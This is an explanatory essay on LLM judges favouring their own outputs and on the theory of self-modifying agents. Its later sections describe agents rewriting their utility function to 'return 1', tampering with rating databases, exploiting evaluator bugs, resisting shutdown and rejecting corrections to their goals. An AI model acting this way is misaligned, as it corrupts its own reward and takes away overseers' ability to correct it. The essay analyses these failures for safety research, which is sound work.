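Every measurement of self-preference needs a standard for how good the work really is, and human labels are the most direct one. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) credit a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues with using human preferences to separate bias from justified choices. But human labels are expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that having three people grade each of 2,000 replies would cost $5,000 to $7,500. They paid $77.81 to have two language models grade the replies instead.

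Questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems, need no graders. The judge chooses between its own answer and another model's, and a program checks which is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as how often the judge votes for itself minus how often it deserves to win. Let w be the share of comparisons it deserves to win, v the probability that it votes for itself in those, and u the probability that it votes for itself in the rest. Then

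bias = wv + (1 − w)u − w = (1 − w)u − w(1 − v).

The first term covers undeserved votes the judge gives itself, and the second covers votes it deserves but doesn't give itself. If w is 0.6, v is 0.9 and u is 0.5, the bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, Roytburg and colleagues focus on u, the rate of undeserved votes.

When a task has no answer key, researchers compare the judge's opinion of an answer with outside judges' opinions of the same answer. This holds the answer's quality fixed, but it assumes the outside judges are right.

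### Recognition or difficulty?

The claim that models favour their own writing because they recognise it goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). As Barzdukas and colleagues summarise it, leading models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and the models that were better at recognition had a stronger preference. Fine-tuning increased both recognition and preference. The outputs were summaries of news articles, so a judge might have preferred its own because they were better.

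Later studies used verifiable answers or outside judges to control for quality, and still found models voting for their own inferior work. Roytburg and colleagues argue that many of these votes have nothing to do with authorship. A model that gets a question wrong will often have trouble recognising the right answer too. Suppose the assistant gets 40 questions wrong and can only guess when it compares each wrong reply with a right one. It will vote for itself about 20 times. An experimenter would record that it wrongly favoured itself 50% of the time, although it would have guessed the same way about anyone's replies.

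To control for this, they took a wrong answer from another model for each question the judge had got wrong, and had the judge compare it with the same competing answer. They then subtracted the rate at which the judge voted for other models' wrong answers from the rate at which it voted for its own. In the example, the result is zero.

They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only about 10% of the measured bias remained, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. More of the bias tended to remain in larger models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, and only 0.3 points of that remained. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time and for other models' about 43% of the time, which leaves 19 points.

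The rerun of Panickssery's experiment showed no self-preference. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, and chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. But GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, and it comes from the same developer as both judges, so its labels may not be neutral.

The part of the effect that the control removes still matters for a system that selects by self-score. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, which would do the same damage whether the cause was authorship or difficulty. The control could also hide a preference for wrong answers that resemble the judge's own. If other models write such answers too, the subtraction counts that preference as difficulty.

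### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used outside judges on a larger scale. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and with the authors' names hidden. The researchers took the average rank the seven outside judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank its own author gave it. Leniency can't affect this measure, because a judge that likes every answer still has to rank them.

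All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Random error would have moved answers down as often as up. The table shows five of the eight judges. The average ranks are calculated from how often each judge put its own answer above a competitor's, and the last column compares marks on a scale of 0 to 5.

| Judge | Own answers' rank from this judge | Own answers' rank from outside judges | Places gained | Own mark minus outside mark |
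|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

A simple count of wins would have been a misleading measure of whether models favour their own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the outside judges also thought they were the best overall. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2%, but the outside judges ranked them lower still. Marks are misleading too. GPT-5.6 Terra marked everyone harshly, so it gave its own answers lower marks than the outside judges did, but it still ranked them more than two places higher than those judges did.

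The number of places a model can gain is also limited. The outside judges ranked Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could gain only about one place, and it gained nearly that much.

The result held when the judges ranked the answers without a list of criteria. It was weaker, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models conducted simulated consultations with patients and ranked the transcripts.

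This is strong evidence that models rank their own answers higher than other models rank them, but weaker evidence that the higher rankings are wrong, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. Different preferences could also produce the result. A model that favours long, detailed medical advice will write answers of that kind and rank them above short ones, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own.

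### Judges that mark themselves down

Other measurements show the opposite bias in some models. Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 general questions, and two outside models marked the answers out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their marks differed by 0.25 or less. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of these classifications on deliberately difficult cases.

Each model then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order swapped the second time. A vote for itself counted only if the model chose its own answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model chose one designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

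Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%.

If each answer in a pair serves once as the designated one, the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the model keeps its choice when their order is swapped. It therefore corrects for indecision but not for taste. It also makes a very indecisive model look fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.7% on both measures because it almost always changed its choice when the order changed.

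*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used three large models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, to compare feedback that smaller models from the same families had written for story writers. The Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families' feedback win rates 3.80 and 2.63 points higher than the other judges did, while the Qwen judge gave Qwen's feedback a win rate 2.78 points lower. Stahl and colleagues consider all three effects small.

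These mixed results are hard to reconcile with the medical study, where every judge favoured itself. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.65 places, while in Yang's test the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest on itself. The studies used different models, questions and measures, any of which could explain the reversal.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

If models favour their own answers because they recognise them, naming the model that wrote each answer should strengthen the bias. Ansari and colleagues tried this on 200 of their medical questions, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding names is therefore a poor safeguard, since it did not reduce the bias.

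*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of labels, using a task with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could tell which model had made one about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

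Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for how severe each judge was and how good each model's selections were. The average bias was 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, and 0.18 points when they included them, but a further analysis of all ten that let the bias vary by judge found no significant average preference for their own selections.

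They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge scored each selection again, once with a label calling it "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. Six of the ten judges raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for the "other" label but did not raise them for the "own" label.

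When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

The two studies can both be right. The medical study showed judges names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", and a model may not connect its product name with itself. A name's reputation can also affect scores. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several companies' models. The medical answers also already contained any style a judge might respond to, so a name may have added little.

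Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed another explanation in 2024, that judges favour text they find predictable, which usually includes their own. Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled result counts against this, because a judge should have found its own typical selections familiar but did not favour them. However, a familiar choice of ingredients may matter less than familiar wording, which their task excluded.

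Barzdukas and colleagues looked for the cause inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. When the model chose its own summary and outside judges considered this unjustified, three of the four vectors reversed that choice 97% of the time. The same vectors also reversed between 47% and 93% of the justified choices, so part of their effect may have been to make the model less likely to choose its own summaries regardless of quality.

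Whatever the cause, a program that prompts the help-desk assistant to score "your new reply" adds an error that it could avoid by leaving out "your".

### Its own work or any machine's?

Much of the evidence above compares models with models, so it doesn't show how a judge would treat its own work beside a person's. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models favoured machine-written clinical answers over human ones, partly because of their length and wording. A judge that ranks its own answer above a person's may therefore be favouring its own work or machine-made work in general. An experimenter could separate the two by adding work of the same quality from a different model. A judge that favours machine-made work in general would rate it as highly as its own.

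### What the bias would do to a choice among variants

A judge that favours its own outputs would probably also favour variants whose outputs resemble them. It would then underrate a better variant that works in an unfamiliar way. This is an inference, because no model in these studies had to choose among altered copies of itself. The studies also cover only language models that grade outputs, not estimators that score a whole policy from its weights.

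The harm depends on whether the good variants resemble the current model. In the earlier example of 100 variants, true rewards and scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose 50 of those variants resemble the current model, and the resemblance adds 5 points to their scores. If the two groups are equally good on average, one of the similar variants wins 87% of the time instead of 50%, but the winner's true reward falls only from 8.9 to 8.5 points above average.

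If the unfamiliar variants are 5 points better on average, the bonus for resemblance cancels their whole advantage, and each group wins half the time. The winner is then 11.4 points better than the average similar variant, whereas an unbiased judge would have found one 12.8 points better. So the bias does the most harm when the current model's way of working needs to change.

The closest evidence comes from image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that can process images write captions for 4,500 pictures, then score their own captions and one another's. All twelve favoured their own, even after adjustment for each judge's leniency and the quality of each model's captions. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, also favoured two of its successors, whose developers had reused parts of it or data derived from it. It scored their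 captions 1.3 and 1.4 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. In a version of the test that supplied human captions for reference, it scored captions from an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-VL, 3.25 standard deviations lower than the average judge did.

Models did not always favour their relatives. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the twelve scores they gave one another were above average. A judge like Stahl's Qwen model, which was harsher on its own family, might choose a worse variant because it was unfamiliar.

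## What if the new version would also judge differently?

A reward estimator biased toward familiar work still applies one standard to every variant, but some variants change the standard itself. For example, an edit to the help-desk assistant might leave its replies unchanged but alter its reward estimator, or the goal behind the estimator, such as how much weight speed gets relative to completeness. The old and new versions may then produce different rankings of the two, so the designer has to decide which version's scores to use.

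The present version's scores, which seem the natural choice, may contain the mistake that the edit corrects. But if the new version's scores are used instead, a variant whose estimator returns 1 for every reply would get a perfect score, however badly it treats customers.

### Three agents and a full-marks variant

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses what idealised agents would do with such a choice. At every step, the agent picks an action in the world and the policy or goal it will have at the next step. The goal is a *utility function*, u, which scores the history so far between 0 and 1. The agent takes the option with the highest expected sum of future scores, discounted by γ. It knows what every change to itself would do.

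The three agents differ only in how they calculate the value Q of an option:

ignorant agent: Q = E[uₜ + γ Vₜ(π)]

hedonistic agent: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γ V(π)]

realistic agent: Q = E[uₜ + γ Vₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, uₜ is the present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one chosen for the next step. V is the value of everything that comes later. Vₜ is calculated using the present utility function for that whole future, while the hedonistic agent's V is calculated using whatever function the agent will have at each later step. The policy in brackets is the one assumed to be acting, either the present policy π or the policy after the change, πₜ₊₁.

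Suppose the assistant solves 60% of its customers' problems each day, its present utility function scores each day by the share solved, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If nothing changes, the total is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. The assistant can instead switch, starting tomorrow, to a utility function that scores every day as 1. The new function rates all replies equally, so suppose the assistant then solves only 20% of problems.

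| Agent | Expected behaviour after the switch | Standard applied | Value of keeping | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Solves 60% | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Hedonistic | Solves 60% | Later | 6 | 10 |
| Realistic | Solves 20% | Present | 6 | 2.4 |

The ignorant agent overlooks the effect of the switch on its own behaviour, so it rates the two options equally and may or may not switch. If it does, the real total by the original standard is 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. Designers can easily build such an agent by assuming that its actions affect only the outside world. Everitt and colleagues show how this assumption can fail with the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

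The hedonistic agent makes the switch because a mark of 1 every day adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the highest total possible. The same sum made writing one's own top grade unbeatable in Africa and Ting's proof. Foreseeing the drop to 20% would not change the decision, since the new function gives a 1 to bad days too. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1". It then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only remaining goal is to stop anyone from changing the function back. They warn that such an agent could be hard to shut down, although other versions might be indifferent to shutdown.

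The realistic agent predicts the drop and scores it by its present standard, so it refuses the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent's first policy is the best possible by the realistic calculation, every later policy it switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function. For a proof by contradiction, suppose the agent switched to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent's model gives every observation a probability above zero, so even one worse response would lower the expected total. Keeping the present policy would then have had a higher value, and an agent that always takes the highest-valued option would have kept it.

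The theorem doesn't rule out harmless changes, such as rewriting the program to run faster. This is an advantage over punishing all self-modification, which would block useful edits along with dangerous ones.

### Goal preservation and the Gödel machine

Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it, so giving it up looks like a loss by the system's current goal. The three agents show that this argument assumes the system foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal.

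Schmidhuber built both conditions into the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, as measured by its present utility function. The full-marks variant doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody can prove that an assistant indifferent to customers will solve more of their problems. Coding agents named after the machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test each edited copy instead of requiring a proof.

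*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion without requiring the agent to prove anything about its code. In the paper, the agent changes its policy only if another is strictly better. A strictly better policy would have to do better after some later observation, but the current policy already picks the best option after every observation, so no strictly better policy exists.

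Hibbard's conclusion that the agent keeps its present policy depends partly on a tie-breaking rule. The proof shows only that keeping the policy is always among the best options, and the rule makes the agent keep it whenever there is a tie. Keeping the present policy is also among the ignorant agent's best options, but without such a rule that agent might switch anyway. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and show that a realistic agent's choices stay optimal however it breaks ties.

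Both proofs assume that the world does not respond to the agent's inner workings. Suppose a large client could inspect the assistant and would send it more work only if the assistant valued speed above all else. Changing the assistant's goal might then produce better results even by its current standard, and neither proof would apply.

### The price of judging by the present standard

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well, because they measure performance by the utility function the agent started with. That function scores well by its own standard, as Lewis's immodest methods do, but this isn't evidence that it is a good function.

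The help desk's original estimator was a bad one. It gave the confident variant 0.74 and the clarifying variant 0.66, although their true rewards were 0.58 and 0.70. Suppose the company has adopted the confident variant, and the engineers now offer the assistant a corrected estimator that would lead it to ask clarifying questions. If the assistant's goal is a high score from its present estimator, it expects the correction to lower that score from 0.74 to 0.66 a day. A realistic agent therefore rejects the correction, and the help desk continues to solve 58% of problems when it could solve 70%.

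The refusal comes from the same calculation that ruled out the full-marks variant. A model that judges by its present standard will reject any change to that standard that would lead it to behave differently, whether the change inflates its scores or fixes a fault. AI safety researchers call a system's willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*, and Everitt and colleagues list its absence as one of the realistic agent's main faults.

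Some designers would like an agent to start with a rough utility function and revise it as it learns its goals. A realistic agent would compare each expected revision with its present function and might turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Agents also need to try unfamiliar actions occasionally to find out how the world works. The usual methods for making them do so lower expected total utility, so a realistic agent may remove those methods.

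The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it, so it doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. If the assistant is a realistic agent whose utility function is the average rating in a database, it will keep that function but may still edit the database. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this kind of tampering, while a broader use of the word also covers models writing their own grades.

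Hibbard proposes to remove the motive by defining utility over the state of the world, as the agent's learned model represents it, rather than over what the agent observes. In one example, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action matches the current value of a true-or-false variable in its environment. It can observe the variable or make itself observe anything it likes. An agent that observes honestly can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that fakes its observations loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so faking lowers its utility.

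This requires the designers to describe the right variable before the agent has learned its model, and their description may not match anything the agent learns. Hibbard also shows the effect only in two small examples, without a general proof.

If the standard is what customers value, the assistant could also raise its score by teaching them to expect very little. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) suggests a utility function that judges outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. The values customers held before the assistant began talking to them would then set the standard for its later behavior. This blocks the manipulation, but it would also ignore any change of mind that customers had good reasons for.

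### Why predictions have to face the past

The assistant that refused the corrected estimator treated the estimator's mark as its goal. Suppose instead that its goal is to solve problems, and that the estimator only predicts how many it will solve. The correction then changes a belief but not the goal. Even then, if the assistant judges the correction by predicting its results, it will use its present beliefs. The correction will still look like a mistake, because the assistant currently believes that confident replies will solve 74% of problems.

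Hibbard's answer is that looking ahead is the wrong test for a prediction model. An existing model cannot tell the agent that a rival is more accurate, because it supplies the very forecasts against which the rival would be compared. The agent has to compare both models with what has already happened. In Hibbard's framework it adopts the model q that maximises

P(h|q) × 2^(−|q|),

where h is the history of its actions and observations, P(h|q) is the probability that the model gives to that history, and |q| is the length of the model in bits. The second factor favours shorter models.

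Suppose the help desk has records of 100 confident replies, and customers reported that 58 of them solved the problem. The present model gives each reply a 74% chance of success, and a rival gives it 58%. The rival makes these records

(0.58/0.74)⁵⁸ × (0.42/0.26)⁴²

times as probable as the present model does, or about 400 times. The assistant should therefore adopt the rival unless it is at least nine bits longer.

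Predicting future replies gives the opposite answer. The present model predicts 74 successes in the next 100 replies, a result that would favour it by a factor of about 260. But it would make this kind of prediction whether or not the model was accurate, so the prediction is not evidence for the model.

The test on past data works because customers supplied the outcomes. If the records held the estimator's own grades instead, the test would repeat Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge. The records must also include the kind of reply being judged.

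A record of this kind cannot settle whether a goal should change. Customers' reports show how many problems the assistant solved, but not how much a quick answer should count relative to a complete one. Hibbard therefore keeps the forward-looking test for changes to the utility function, and uses the present function to evaluate them. A designer who receives a new estimator should first find out which kind of change it makes. If it predicts outcomes differently, the designer can compare it with the old estimator on past cases with known outcomes, but if it values the same outcomes differently, someone has to choose which values to use.

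### Small mistakes that grow

All of these results concern agents that always find the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents that are slightly imperfect and find that the outcome depends greatly on where the imperfection lies.

Suppose the agent has the right goal and the right beliefs, but the option it picks at the start may fall short of the best one by up to ε. That option includes the choice of its future policies. If a policy it adopts would lose an amount δ from step t onwards, discounting shrinks the loss to γ^(t−1) δ when the agent looks at it from the first step. The agent may accept anything up to ε, so the loss that eventually arrives can be as large as

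δ = ε/γ^(t−1),

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose.

With γ at 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the limits are as follows. The highest possible total is 10.

| Source of error | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Picks options up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 at first, 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, all 10 after 66 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 at any step |
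| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 at any step |

An assistant with the first kind of error could approve a successor that behaves well for two months of daily steps and then stops solving problems altogether. That failure counts for at most 0.01 on the first day because it is so distant. Heavier discounting makes the limit rise faster.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the designers discounted the future. If they really care that little about later customers, they have lost at most 0.01 by their own measure. But designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, the agent can drift away from their goal while making almost no error by its own calculation.

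Errors of knowledge and a wrong discount rate do not grow in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong goal never makes a change that looks worse by that goal, so it stays about as wrong as it was. But the help desk's estimator is wrong by up to 0.16, which still allows a loss of 3.2 out of 10, and a realistic agent would preserve that error indefinitely.

Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases and stress that not every such agent would deteriorate. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any step, that its errors have a strict upper limit instead of a typical size, and that nobody can step in to correct it. Regular outside checks would break the last assumption, because engineers measuring performance every week would see a bad successor within days of its failure.

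### Aiming at the score or at the outcome

A realistic agent keeps its estimator, but it may still look for whatever the estimator overrates. Some AI safety researchers therefore object to any design in which one part of a system proposes plans solely to get high grades from another part.

Two assistants might both discover that their scores go up if they ask for a rating before the customer has tried the advice. The first aims for replies that its estimator will score highly, so it counts this as a success. The second aims to solve problems and uses its estimator as a forecast, so it takes the higher scores as a sign that the forecast has gone wrong, because it is solving no more problems than before.

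The score-seeking assistant thus searches for its evaluator's mistakes as part of its ordinary work. It doesn't have to tamper with the evaluator, since it can choose plans that the evaluator overrates. If the designers strengthen the evaluator, they have a system whose two parts work against each other. The evaluator is also at a disadvantage because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a single badly overrated one can win, which is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. The objectors add that the problem is equally bad for simple and complicated goals, which suggests to them that the design is at fault.

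An agent that aims at the outcome has a reason to avoid fooling itself. If it can predict that a certain kind of search will find plans that only look good, it will expect that search to solve fewer problems and will spend its time elsewhere. On this view, its goals can be somewhat imprecise without disaster, because no part of the system is searching for ways to exploit their flaws. The objection to aiming at grades does not extend to using them in training, since a grade can shape an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal.

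Critics of the argument against score-seeking reply that the same errors return when designers try to instil the right goal, because designers have to recognise good behaviour to reward it. Suppose they assume that a problem has been solved when the customer stops writing, and reward those conversations. The assistant may learn to value silence, even from customers who have given up. It will then pursue silence directly and competently, without needing to fool an evaluator. A perfect evaluator and a perfectly instilled goal are both unrealistic, so the comparison depends on how large the errors are in each case, which the argument does not establish.

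The objectors have a partial answer. An evaluator used only in training has to be right only about the behaviour that comes up there, whereas a score-seeking agent keeps giving its evaluator new plans for as long as it runs. But a goal that worked in training can also go wrong when a more capable agent meets new situations. And an evaluator could be harder to fool than the argument implies if it saw both the plan and the reasoning behind it.

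The critics also argue that considering only a few plans does not make an agent safe, because the risk depends on where those plans came from. In the earlier example of equally good variants, with scoring errors of 5 points, the best-scoring of three random variants is overrated by about 4 points on average. If each of the three had already come first among 1,000 others on the same estimator, the winner would be overrated by more than 16 points. Training a model to propose high-scoring plans applies much the same selection before the agent compares any of them.

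One advantage of an outside evaluator is that designers can correct its mistakes, and an agent that follows the evaluator's scores will then change course. The realistic agent's worst fault is that it would resist correction if its own goal were mistaken. But an agent that aims for high *future* scores from the evaluator has the hedonistic agent's motive to make the evaluator more lenient. Suppose the agent considers a plan to find a software bug that sends the evaluator's output to infinity. The present evaluator would reject the plan as useless to customers, but a forecast of the evaluator's later output would rank it above every other plan.

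An agent that scores changes by its present standard tends to refuse corrections, while one that scores them by the standard it would have after the change tends to weaken that standard. A designer can avoid both problems by taking the decision away from the agent. Some working systems replace their evaluator during a search, and whether that is safe depends on who or what determines that the replacement is better. At the help desk, the company could use customers' reports to choose between two sets of predictions, but it would have to choose between two goals itself.

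## When does self-scoring work?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A person can check a completed sudoku grid in seconds, but may need half an hour to fill one in. If checking is also easier for a language model, it can write several answers, keep the ones it judges to be right and learn from them. This is the main argument for self-scoring, and experiments support it for some models and tasks.

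### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the argument into a measurable quantity. One model, f, writes many answers, and a checker, g, scores them. Answers with high scores then get more weight, or the low-scoring ones are thrown away. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting change in true reward:

gap(f, g) = J(f re-weighted by g) − J(f)

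When f and g are the same model, the gap is what one round of self-scoring could gain.

Suppose the help-desk assistant answers a certain question correctly with probability p. When it checks its own replies, it accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones, and the company discards the rest. Right replies then make up pa/(pa + (1 − p)b) of those that remain, so

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b)/(pa + (1 − p)b).

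If 60% of replies are right (p = 0.6), and the checker accepts 90% of right replies (a = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (b = 0.4), then 77% of the accepted replies are right. Even a poor checker helps a little, as long as it accepts right replies more often than wrong ones (a > b). The checker makes no difference when p is 0 or 1, because the replies are then all wrong or all right.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of language models, using 128 answers per problem. On mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models improved on their own answers when they reasoned before judging them. The smallest models mostly did not, although they solved some of the problems. With some checking methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with training compute.

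Their sudoku results show that a task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. On 4 × 4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% unaided, and 25.8% of the answers it accepted were right. The 7B version solved 2.1% and gained nothing by checking.

Repeating the process stopped helping after two or three rounds of training on self-selected answers, when the gap was close to zero. Larger models didn't keep improving for more rounds than smaller ones. The help-desk example suggests why repetition stops helping. If the assistant always gives the same verdict on the same reply, it will accept every wrong reply left after the first round again, so accuracy stays at 77%. Song and colleagues also found that later models were less likely to produce at least one right answer in a large batch of samples, perhaps because the models couldn't recognise rare right answers.

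Some of the apparent improvement came from learning the answer format that the test required, not from checking. Training taught two of the models this format, so they gained more in the first round than the gap predicted.

### Recognising facts

Self-scoring barely improved accuracy on trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and selecting among its own answers added less than a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little.

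In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts weakened their ability to recognise answers less than their ability to produce them. Similarly, when GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were tested on real stock prices and basketball scores, they could often recognise the right figure but not supply it for older or less widely reported events.

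The two studies measured different abilities. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models to check answers that others had proposed, whereas self-improvement requires a model to pick the right answers from among its own. If a model recognises a fact but never states it, its p is zero and it has no right answers to select.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions. The models began giving the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new and the old ones. If a setting in the help desk's software moves to another menu, an assistant retrained on the new instructions might therefore still approve replies that name the old menu.

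### Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early system. The model, which started as Llama 2 70B, wrote several responses to each prompt and then scored them when prompted to act as a judge. Training taught it to prefer the responses it had scored higher. After three rounds, it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions.

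Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at judging. This matters because a judge that stays the same while the policy improves eventually stops giving useful feedback and encourages reward hacking, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore also has the model grade its own judgments and trains it on those grades. This may correct careless judgments, but the grades come from the same model and could share its systematic mistakes.

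The early gains from self-scoring were mostly in following instructions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-scoring methods performed poorly in mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output can't give it new information about the world, so any improvement needs another explanation. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest that the model already contains the knowledge but has trouble using it. They use *sharpening* to mean any process that shifts a model towards the answers it scores highest.

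The main example uses the simplest self-score, the logarithm of the probability the model gives a whole answer. The answer with the highest score can differ from the one the model would normally write, because a language model builds its answers piece by piece. Suppose the model begins a reply with "Restart" 60% of the time and "Update" 40% of the time. "Restart" has three equally likely continuations, while "Update" has one continuation with a probability of 0.9. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a reply with a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. But the most likely complete reply starts with "Update" and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

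Finding the most probable complete answer is extremely hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A practical method is therefore to sample many answers and keep the most probable one. Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 samples on seven models and six tasks, and it often beat choosing the most probable word at each step. Training a model on the selected answers then improved its performance without the need to draw 50 samples for each new question.

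Sharpening helps only if probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues found that one small model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers on mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. When wrong answers are more probable, sharpening makes the model worse, as in the earlier example of a policy that gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version that repeats sharpening, using the latest model's log-probabilities as the reward in each round. Repeating it would strengthen such an error every round.

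The model must also produce good answers often enough for the samples to include them. A batch of 50 samples will almost certainly include an answer with a probability of 0.36, but only about 5% of batches will include one with a probability of 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that training on selected samples depends on this coverage. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can work without it.

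### Why rewards based on probabilities generalise poorly

Graders that use the implicit reward described earlier failed the paraphrase test that explicit reward models passed. This reward is appealing because it also comes from a model's output probabilities, so any language model trained on human preferences could score itself without a separate grader.

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how training on one preference changes the scores of other replies. For an explicit reward model whose internal representations stay fixed, the change in a new reply's score is proportional to

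⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩,

where each h is the list of numbers by which the network represents a prompt and reply, and the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Two replies with the same meaning usually have similar representations. If one of them is the preferred reply, the other's score tends to rise too.

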